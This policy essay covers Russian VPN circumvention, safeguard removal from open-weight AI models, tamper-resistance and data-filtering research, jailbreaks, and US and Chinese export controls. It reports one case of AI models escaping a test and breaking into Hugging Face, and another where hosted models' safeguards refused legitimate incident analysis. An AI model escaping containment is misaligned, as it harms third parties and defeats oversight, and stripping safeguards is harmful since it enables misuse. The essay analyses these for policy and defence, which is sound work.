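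The Russian government made considerable progress if it wanted to move everyday conversation onto an app under Russian control, but the block was a poor way to keep independent news from people who look for it. In the second half of March, pro-government channels on Telegram lost about 40% of their views, while opposition channels lost 17%. OSW attributed the difference to the opposition audience's wider use of VPNs. The block therefore had the most effect on readers the government had the least reason to stop. The loss of casual readers still matters to an opposition that hopes to persuade the undecided, and Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026) found that the use of Telegram channels for news had halved after the block.

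### When circumvention becomes ordinary

The blocks appear to have strengthened the social norms that favour circumvention. *VPN как коммунальный платёж* (Antipov, 2026) describes three focus groups with VPN users, run by the research groups RKS Global and Witness Research Centre. Some participants treated a VPN subscription as a household bill, like their internet connection. They shared access with friends and set up VPNs for older relatives. In one case, a technically skilled person ran a private server for friends and their families, who shared the cost. Three focus groups are too few to show how common this is, but Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev regularly and openly posts on X, which nobody in Russia can open without a VPN.

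The cost of breaking a norm, n in the compliance condition, is close to zero if friends and officials break the rule openly, and it can become negative if relatives expect help in breaking it. Mutual help also reduces c for people who couldn't have set up a VPN themselves. When a state blocks a popular service, citizens can therefore learn to help each other get around the block. This is much less likely when few people miss the service.

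Norms did not keep everyone on the blocked apps. Some participants switched to services that work without a VPN because they were tired of failed connections or had to stay reachable for work. Participants said they would stop evading the blocks if the restrictions ended or if they faced criminal punishment for using a VPN. VPN use was still legal in June 2026, although a 2025 law made it an aggravating circumstance in other crimes. In October CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026) reported that investigators had begun citing a suspect's VPN as a reason for pretrial detention. This threatens people already under investigation, but an ordinary user's chance of punishment remains close to zero. A general ban with real penalties might change that, but it would make a large part of the population offenders, including some of the officials who would have to enforce it.

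## Safeguards inside published AI models

When a Russian VPN provider moves to a new server, Roskomnadzor, the country's internet regulator, can find and block that server too, because the traffic still passes through equipment the regulator controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot intervene again in this way once people have copied the weights, because it has no control over the computers that run them. The only safeguards certain to come with every copy are those trained into the model, and the people they are supposed to stop can remove them by retraining it.

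### What a developer gives up by publishing

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off filters a developer publishes along with the weights. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot investigate suspicious requests or close accounts.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Safety tests are also somewhat less useful for open-weight models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered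 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, noted that the developer tests one model before release, but many people then use altered versions that nobody is required to test.

The freedom to alter a model and run it unobserved has legitimate uses too. People adapt open-weight models to languages that large companies neglect, and hospitals or law firms can run them without sending confidential data to anyone. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

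### What removal costs and how common it is

Toh and Jain reviewed published experiments and put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few hundred dollars of computing. Casper and colleagues thought that someone might be able to remove them in minutes, for tens of dollars, even from a model built to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They also reported that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. That figure does not measure how many people use the altered models or what they use them for.

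Most users never alter a model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expected many to lack the skill or the incentive, and were more concerned about highly motivated attackers. But an unskilled user can download a model that someone else has altered, so this is another case of "break once, run everywhere". The formula for console attacks, R/M + m, also applies here. If removing the safeguards costs $300 and 1,000 people use the result, each person's share is 30 cents. A defence that makes removal 20 times as expensive raises that share to only $6. The defence helps much more if nobody with the necessary skill will pay $6,000, or if those who do pay keep the result to themselves.

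Hosting sites can increase m, the effort required of each later user, by taking down altered models. Bengio and colleagues considered this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined user can look for a copy elsewhere. The sites also struggle to identify models that break their rules because people upload so many models.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Casper and colleagues accepted that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Defences can therefore only make tampering more burdensome. One approach simulates tampering during training so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Another, called unlearning, trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge.

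Researchers measure resistance to fine-tuning partly in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Inventors often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested these defences, many failed within dozens of steps, and the best lasted several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning hides dangerous knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

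The inventors' results differ from everyone else's partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) called this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation and offered a common test, which it applied to 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering. Until developers adopt such a test, a claim that a model is tamper-resistant means little unless it specifies the attack.

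Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none of it mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some developers may use defences they do not describe, but developers have little commercial reason to invest in such defences.

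### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could protect an open-weight model by keeping it from learning dangerous information. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), one on an ordinary collection of text and others on versions without documents related to biological threats. An automatic search flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed everything flagged, about 8% to 9% of all documents. In the last stage of training, the milder filter used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

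The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects, but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore less likely to remove the protection by accident.

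O'Brien and colleagues did not think 10,000 steps was a large obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expected good data to be harder to get. The harmless substitute material and test questions they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need, and once one person has taught a model the missing knowledge, others can copy that model.

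Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the missing information. The filtered models used the passage about as well as the unfiltered one did. The researchers noted that someone who can find such a passage gains less from the model, because they could read it themselves. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

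Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with anything. In cybersecurity, the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues considered it an open question whether filtering could separate the two uses. They also cited a test in which filtering had been ineffective on gpt-oss, so its effectiveness may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

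### Newer defences

Two studies from late 2026 extended this work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to models that learn from proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at handling those proteins but not others. The larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, tended to be more affected, and these are the ones developers would most want to restrict.

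In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they pushed the model away from correctly predicting the text they didn't want it to learn. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

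| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Even so, every defence in the study eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training data, or roughly the text of 15 to 20 novels. The totals are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's study, but O'Brien's team tested much larger models on questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical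 text. Neither study shows how these defences would work in the most capable models.

A developer can also decide what to publish by assuming that every safeguard will fail. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, and reported that the fine-tuned version stayed below its threshold for high capability. If the test was thorough, the release did not depend on anyone leaving the safeguards in place. However, attackers can keep improving their methods after the release. Such a test shows only the least that a determined person could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues said of their own attacks.

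Casper and colleagues also discussed partial releases. A developer could keep part of a model on its own computers, or make the model run only on particular secure chips. It could also publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the means of using them. Current methods for doing this can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. All these arrangements preserve some control because users never hold a complete model they can run on their own.

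### How far open-weight models lag, and what the lag is worth

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards does less damage if the model is weaker than the best hosted ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an assessment of how well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the leading ones matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before it. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

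Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

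The value of this lag depends on how long defenders need. If they need D months to prepare for a new ability and open-weight models acquire it L months after hosted ones, society is exposed for D - L months, or not at all if L is larger. With a lag of five months, defenders who need three months to repair software finish in time. If a vaccine takes a year, the exposure lasts seven months. With a lag of eight months, it would have lasted four.

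Game publishers benefited from delay alone, but an open-weight model that can attack a hospital's computers remains dangerous until the hospital fixes the security flaws in them. Uren's newsletter reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given leading security firms access to advanced models to find flaws in widely used software. This early access gives defenders more time to fix flaws, and those with access to the best hosted models should keep an advantage after open-weight models catch up.

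The average lag of open-weight models does not reliably predict when they will gain the next dangerous ability. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The lag also does not result from any safeguard, and it could disappear if the world's best model were open-weight.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

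Some developers publish weights under a licence that restricts how the weights may be used. The licence of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on an altered version to include the same list. Meta's Llama models have come with similar terms. Mozilla points out that models with such licences do not meet the standard definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour.

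Developers seldom enforce these terms. To do so, they must learn of a violation on someone else's computer, then show that the model involved descends from theirs. Comparing two models statistically takes little computation, but Casper and colleagues estimated that tracing ancestry across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also cannot handle models blended from several others, and hidden marks meant to identify a model's output can disappear after ordinary modifications.

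Even a known violation of a model's terms may have no consequences. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said its terms prohibited this, but it had no account to close and little prospect of winning a case against them.

In the compliance condition, a licence adds almost nothing to pF for a private user, and someone planning a serious crime already risks far worse than a civil claim. Companies have more to lose, and most will probably respect a licence for the same reason that Biddle and colleagues expected them to avoid pirated software. Licence terms can also restrain people who mean no harm. Casper and colleagues complained that some major developers of open-weight models use legal language that obstructs good-faith safety testing.

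### Hosted models can be subverted too

Supporters of open weights object that a provider's safeguards are also unreliable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used such a service to remove a model's safeguards without having its weights.

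Toh and Jain replied that a provider can detect an attack of this kind and withdraw access. This is true only of attacks that the provider notices, but it can then correct a hosted model for all users at once, whereas a weakness in published weights is as permanent as the flaw in the first Switch consoles. If 100 people a day would exploit a weakness, closing it after ten days would limit misuse to 1,000 cases, compared with 36,500 in the first year for a published model. Hosting has a much smaller advantage when one person can cause the harm in an afternoon.

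Providers can also take precautions that someone with the weights would leave out. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a model trained to reflect on safety, and mixed a small number of the developer's own examples, such as 30, into customers' fine-tuning data. The model rarely complied with harmful requests even after hostile fine-tuning, while two comparison models complied more than 75% of the time.

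Hosted models lose these advantages if someone steals their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any published one, and defenders would lose the months of warning that the lag now gives them.

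## Attempts to restrict the release and use of open-weight models

Safeguards trained into published weights seldom stop a determined user, so some officials and researchers want the law to restrict the models themselves. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend on which of four acts the ban covers: publishing weights, hosting or distributing copies, using them in a business, or keeping them on a private computer.

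| Forbidden act | Who could enforce the rule | Against whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer's own government | The few organisations able to train leading models | Developers in other countries |
| Hosting or distributing copies | Governments, acting through model-sharing sites and cloud providers | Anyone who needs those services to get or run a model | Foreign sites and copies passed between users |
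| Business use | Regulators, courts and government purchasing offices | Companies with records, auditors and customers | Foreign firms and undisclosed use |
| Private possession | Police | Anyone with a copy | Almost no chance of detection |

Governments can easily find model releases because developers announce them, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home gives no sign of it. For example, if a company using a forbidden model has a 5% chance of losing contracts worth $10 million, its expected loss is $500,000. A hobbyist with a one in 100,000 chance of a $10,000 fine has an expected loss of 10 cents. Police could raise the hobbyist's risk only by searching private computers. Many people accept such searches for images of child abuse, but they would probably not accept them for software that millions use at work.

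### The encryption precedent

The United States tried to control the spread of software long before AI models became a concern. In the early 1990s its export rules classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a State Department licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages and files, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. The State Department allowed people to export printed code but not the same code on a disk, so a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

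Companies obeyed the export controls. Netscape gave its American customers a browser with 128-bit encryption keys and its foreign customers one with only 40 secret bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the export version had about a trillion instead of 3.4 × 10^38. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one of these keys in eight days using spare computer time. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it, but for years they weakened the encryption that most people outside the United States used, which an intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic might have considered a success.

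The rules also faced a constitutional challenge. According to an article in Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech. Requiring him to get permission was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official approves.

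Two of three appeal judges agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where to find it. Bernstein's case therefore left no binding appeal ruling.

### The American rule of January 2025

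The United States first included model weights in its export rules in January 2025, in the Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. It exempted open weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on release policies, quotes the Commerce Department's judgement that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since anyone could already download a stronger one.

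As a result, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to download. The rule made sense as protection against the theft or quiet transfer of secrets, but it did not address the risks of publication. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

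### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

American officials returned to the subject in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Uren reported that the model ranked third among all models, open or closed, on one independent index and second on another. Moonshot said the model still trailed the strongest closed models and promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

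A few days before that date, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Moonshot could face sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American companies may not supply without a licence. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described K3 as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and free for anyone to copy, modify and distribute.

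Sanctions could still have hurt Moonshot, but they could not have removed K3 from the computers of people who had downloaded it, and they might not have prevented a successor. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. If they were right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than Kratsios implied.

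American companies mostly opposed restrictions. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. The signatories accepted that publishing weights carries real risks, but argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one provider, and let outsiders find weaknesses that a closed provider might miss. They were also concerned that restrictions would send more users to Chinese systems, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026).

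Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent out the computers. Closed-model developers have the opposite interest. Uren cites a source quoted by Axios who said that leading AI companies or their allies ask the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. But OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models and still signed the letter, so a company's business does not fully predict its position.

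Opponents of restrictions prevailed at first. In August the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety review for new frontier models, the most capable ones. Reports differ on whether the exemption covers only American models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by American companies, while *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says it seems to cover Chinese ones too. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

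### From a general ban to purchasing rules

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or broadly banned commercial use of their models. Congress had turned to the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A company that built a business program on a Chinese model could therefore lose its federal customers even if it ran the model entirely on American computers.

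A proposed section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning those made from a restricted model by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Otherwise, a contractor could alter a Chinese model slightly and give it a new name. The rule on derivatives will be hard to check because tests of a model's ancestry are still unreliable. But a contractor's employees know which model it used, and the contractor would risk a fraud case by lying.

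Such rules can change behaviour well beyond government. Zhou expected a chilling effect on firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries, since maintaining separate products for the government and other customers is expensive. The rules would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy, and their sponsors mainly want to keep Chinese software out of American agencies.

The Commerce Department's largest technology controls of the autumn also did not restrict published weights. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group analysis from 2 December, describes a November rule on chips and on renting American computing power abroad. In early December, private American companies could apparently still download and use Chinese models.

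### China's Announcement No. 48

The Chinese government was reconsidering open weights at the same time. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported in July that the government might add AI to its export control catalogue. Days earlier, Xi Jinping had called for openness and open source in a speech, which some observers took as a promise to leave developers alone. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi had also called for security and controllability, and judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

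On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes adding 40 technologies to the list of those China bans or restricts from export, and 23 of them concern AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that exporters would need a licence for a large model that meets any one of three tests:

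- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough for the draft to cover, but the ministries exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The draft would therefore apply to a successor of the same size but not to K3.

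The computing test would catch fewer models than it might seem to. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters but activates 23 billion. A model of that design would reach 10^26 operations only after about 725 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. (The estimate leaves out later stages of training, which can add a good deal.) Such a model is also far below 2 trillion parameters, so the draft would restrict it only if it ranked in the top ten.

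The ranking test stops applying to a model once enough others overtake it and it drops out of the top ten, so for efficient models the draft would act more as a delay than as a ban. The size and computing tests do not expire, although a ministry spokesperson promised, in answers carried by iFeng, to remove outdated technologies from the list.

For now the government intends to let publication continue. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the spokesperson said that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. Hosted access through apps, websites or programming interfaces would need no licence. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would need a licence, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get one automatically. Some AI technologies, including the automated generation of malicious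 code, would face an outright export ban. The spokesperson said one reason was the danger that non-state groups might obtain them.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires exporters to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad, and to state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient. But on 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

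Like the notice that the American rules of 2000 required for published encryption code, registration records a release without preventing it. It also gives officials a list of who plans to publish what, and a procedure they could tighten quickly. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described the government as making clear that it can stop the flow of models, even though it is not doing so. The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December, and registration remains mandatory until they do.

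If China refused to license new releases, it would probably restrict open-weight models more than an American ban could. Chinese companies make most of the best ones, and their government can intervene before they publish. The companies have commercial reasons to resist. Z.ai's head of product, Zixuan Li, said in 2025 that the company had to publish its models for people abroad to use them at all.

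### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argued that an American ban on open-weight models would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. An article in Just Security similarly called export controls on open-source models porous and likely to disrupt American innovation. MacCarthy thinks a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he wants safety reviews to cover open-weight models, and a ban on any model that fails.

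MacCarthy replied to Peng that users still need somewhere to download a model and something to run it on. American law can reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A banned model might survive underground, but few ordinary companies would use it, just as few buy stolen card numbers. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has also argued that a ban could work without reaching every user.

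Much of this dispute depends on the size of a model. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download them in roughly three hours, so Peng is right that copying is easy. Running the model is harder because holding the weights in memory takes at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each and cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Most people who want to run K3 at a useful speed must therefore rent computers, which creates the chokepoint MacCarthy describes.

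Restricting open-weight models through cloud providers has weaknesses. A provider that rents out whole machines may not know which model a customer runs on them, and a foreign provider may not care. Smaller models escape such restrictions altogether because they can run without a cloud provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, fits on a single H100 GPU. If small models continue to acquire abilities that only large ones used to have, regulators will have to keep updating rules aimed at cloud providers.

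MacCarthy compared his proposal to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, all of which governments enforce without stopping every offender. Guns are a poor comparison because seizing one reduces the number in circulation, while deleting one copy of a model leaves the others available to copy. Copyright is a closer comparison. Britain's blocks on piracy sites increased legal viewing only when they covered many sites at once. Removing a model from Hugging Face would probably have little effect if other popular sites still offered it, but removing it from most large sites and cloud services at once could make a comparable lawful model the easier choice.

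This would do more against widespread fraud than against a group planning a biological attack, because such a group needs only one copy of a model and might accept slow hardware. Peng's objection is strongest in such cases. MacCarthy's answer is international cooperation, particularly with China, and he suggested that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition for selling any model there. That could influence a company hoping for American customers, but not one that publishes for prestige or expects to sell elsewhere.

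### Acting before publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepted that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argued that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. On this view, the controls are useful before release, when a known company holds the weights in one place. Enforcing them at that stage doesn't require users' cooperation or searches of private computers.

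Banning the release of open-weight models is difficult because every capable developer has to be under a government that enforces the ban. Suppose developers in five countries could each publish a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 - (1/2)^5, or about 97%. If three of the governments forbid publication and their developers obey, the chance falls only to 75%. A fourth ban would lower it to 50%, and a fifth would lower it to zero. The fifth ban therefore reduces the chance by more than the first three combined.

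Restricting access to one country's models can also help another country's. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model and advertised access without borders on 13 June 2026, a day after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two hosted Anthropic models. On 14 June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both teams must have begun their work before the order, so it did not cause the releases, but it gave foreign customers a reason to prefer weights that nobody could withdraw.

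Delaying the release of open-weight models has some value even if only a few governments restrict it. If a developer not covered by the restrictions needs another six months to reach the same ability, defenders gain six months. During that time, a licensing rule could require developers to test their models after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a licensing rule would face the same objection as the encryption controls. Bernstein won in the district court partly because programmers write source code for other people to read. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and the Lawfare article that recounts his case argued that the Constitution therefore gives no general right to distribute them. Another Lawfare article argued that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity,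 though its author accepted that the point is contestable. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and choose the narrowest means.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, thought that the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classed limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, the kind of rule that American courts distrust most. However, in the 2001 appeal over the DVD program DeCSS, the court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld the ban, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court could reason in the same way about a model that helps people build weapons.

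Since the answer is uncertain, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. These might address the judges' objections in the withdrawn appeal opinion in Bernstein's case, which were that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and no duty to justify a refusal promptly in court. Precise thresholds would reduce the discretion, and a short deadline with a quick appeal would largely address the other two objections. Purchasing rules probably raise fewer free-speech problems, because a government that declines to buy a model does not stop anyone from publishing it.

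### Defenders and the case for resilience

Restrictions also take tools away from people who defend computer systems. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to trace which passwords and keys the attackers had touched and to separate real damage from decoys. Uren cited the episode in arguing against an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models. The signatories of the industry letter argued more generally that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

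How much a ban would harm defenders depends on what else they can use. In July the best hosted models refused the work, and a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with weaker open ones. A strong American open-weight model would reduce that harm, as would a way for hosted providers to recognise genuine investigators. A rule could also exempt security work, as the House bill on federal purchases does. The argument from defence is therefore stronger against a sudden general ban than against a narrow one with exceptions. Equal access to models does not guarantee defenders an advantage, because a single flaw they fail to find and repair is enough for an attacker.

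In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a policy of keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them must work everywhere and fails badly after a single leak. They also argued that it concentrates AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when someone misuses a model, for instance by repairing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack.

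Resilience works regardless of who published the model or whether the attacker obeys the law. It also protects against stolen weights and attackers who use no AI. But it takes time and money, and it is uneven. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a hospital may run the unrepaired version for years, and no country can yet produce and distribute a new vaccine within weeks. Restrictions on publication are most useful where defences take longest to build, provided someone is building them.

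## Control of hosted AI models and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Rules on open-weight models have to work before the weights are published, because the developer cannot enforce them afterwards. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers can restrict one customer, one kind of request or everyone who uses the model at any time. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide on the evening the order arrived.

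### What a provider can see and do

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators look for suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They can do this even when the model doesn't detect anything wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. Claude hardly ever refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. Detecting the fraud required looking across many accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

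A provider can also require customers to prove who they are. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude commercially in China, can demand this of accounts that seem to be operating there or reselling access. When it released its Fable 5 model, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so its staff could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that customers disliked this.

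These powers are weaker against people who impersonate someone else. Criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests looked to the provider like a paying customer's.

Safeguards on a hosted model can also inconvenience honest users. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers can then get answers only to requests of little use to an attacker, but programmers with legitimate questions are refused more often.

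### The order of 12 June

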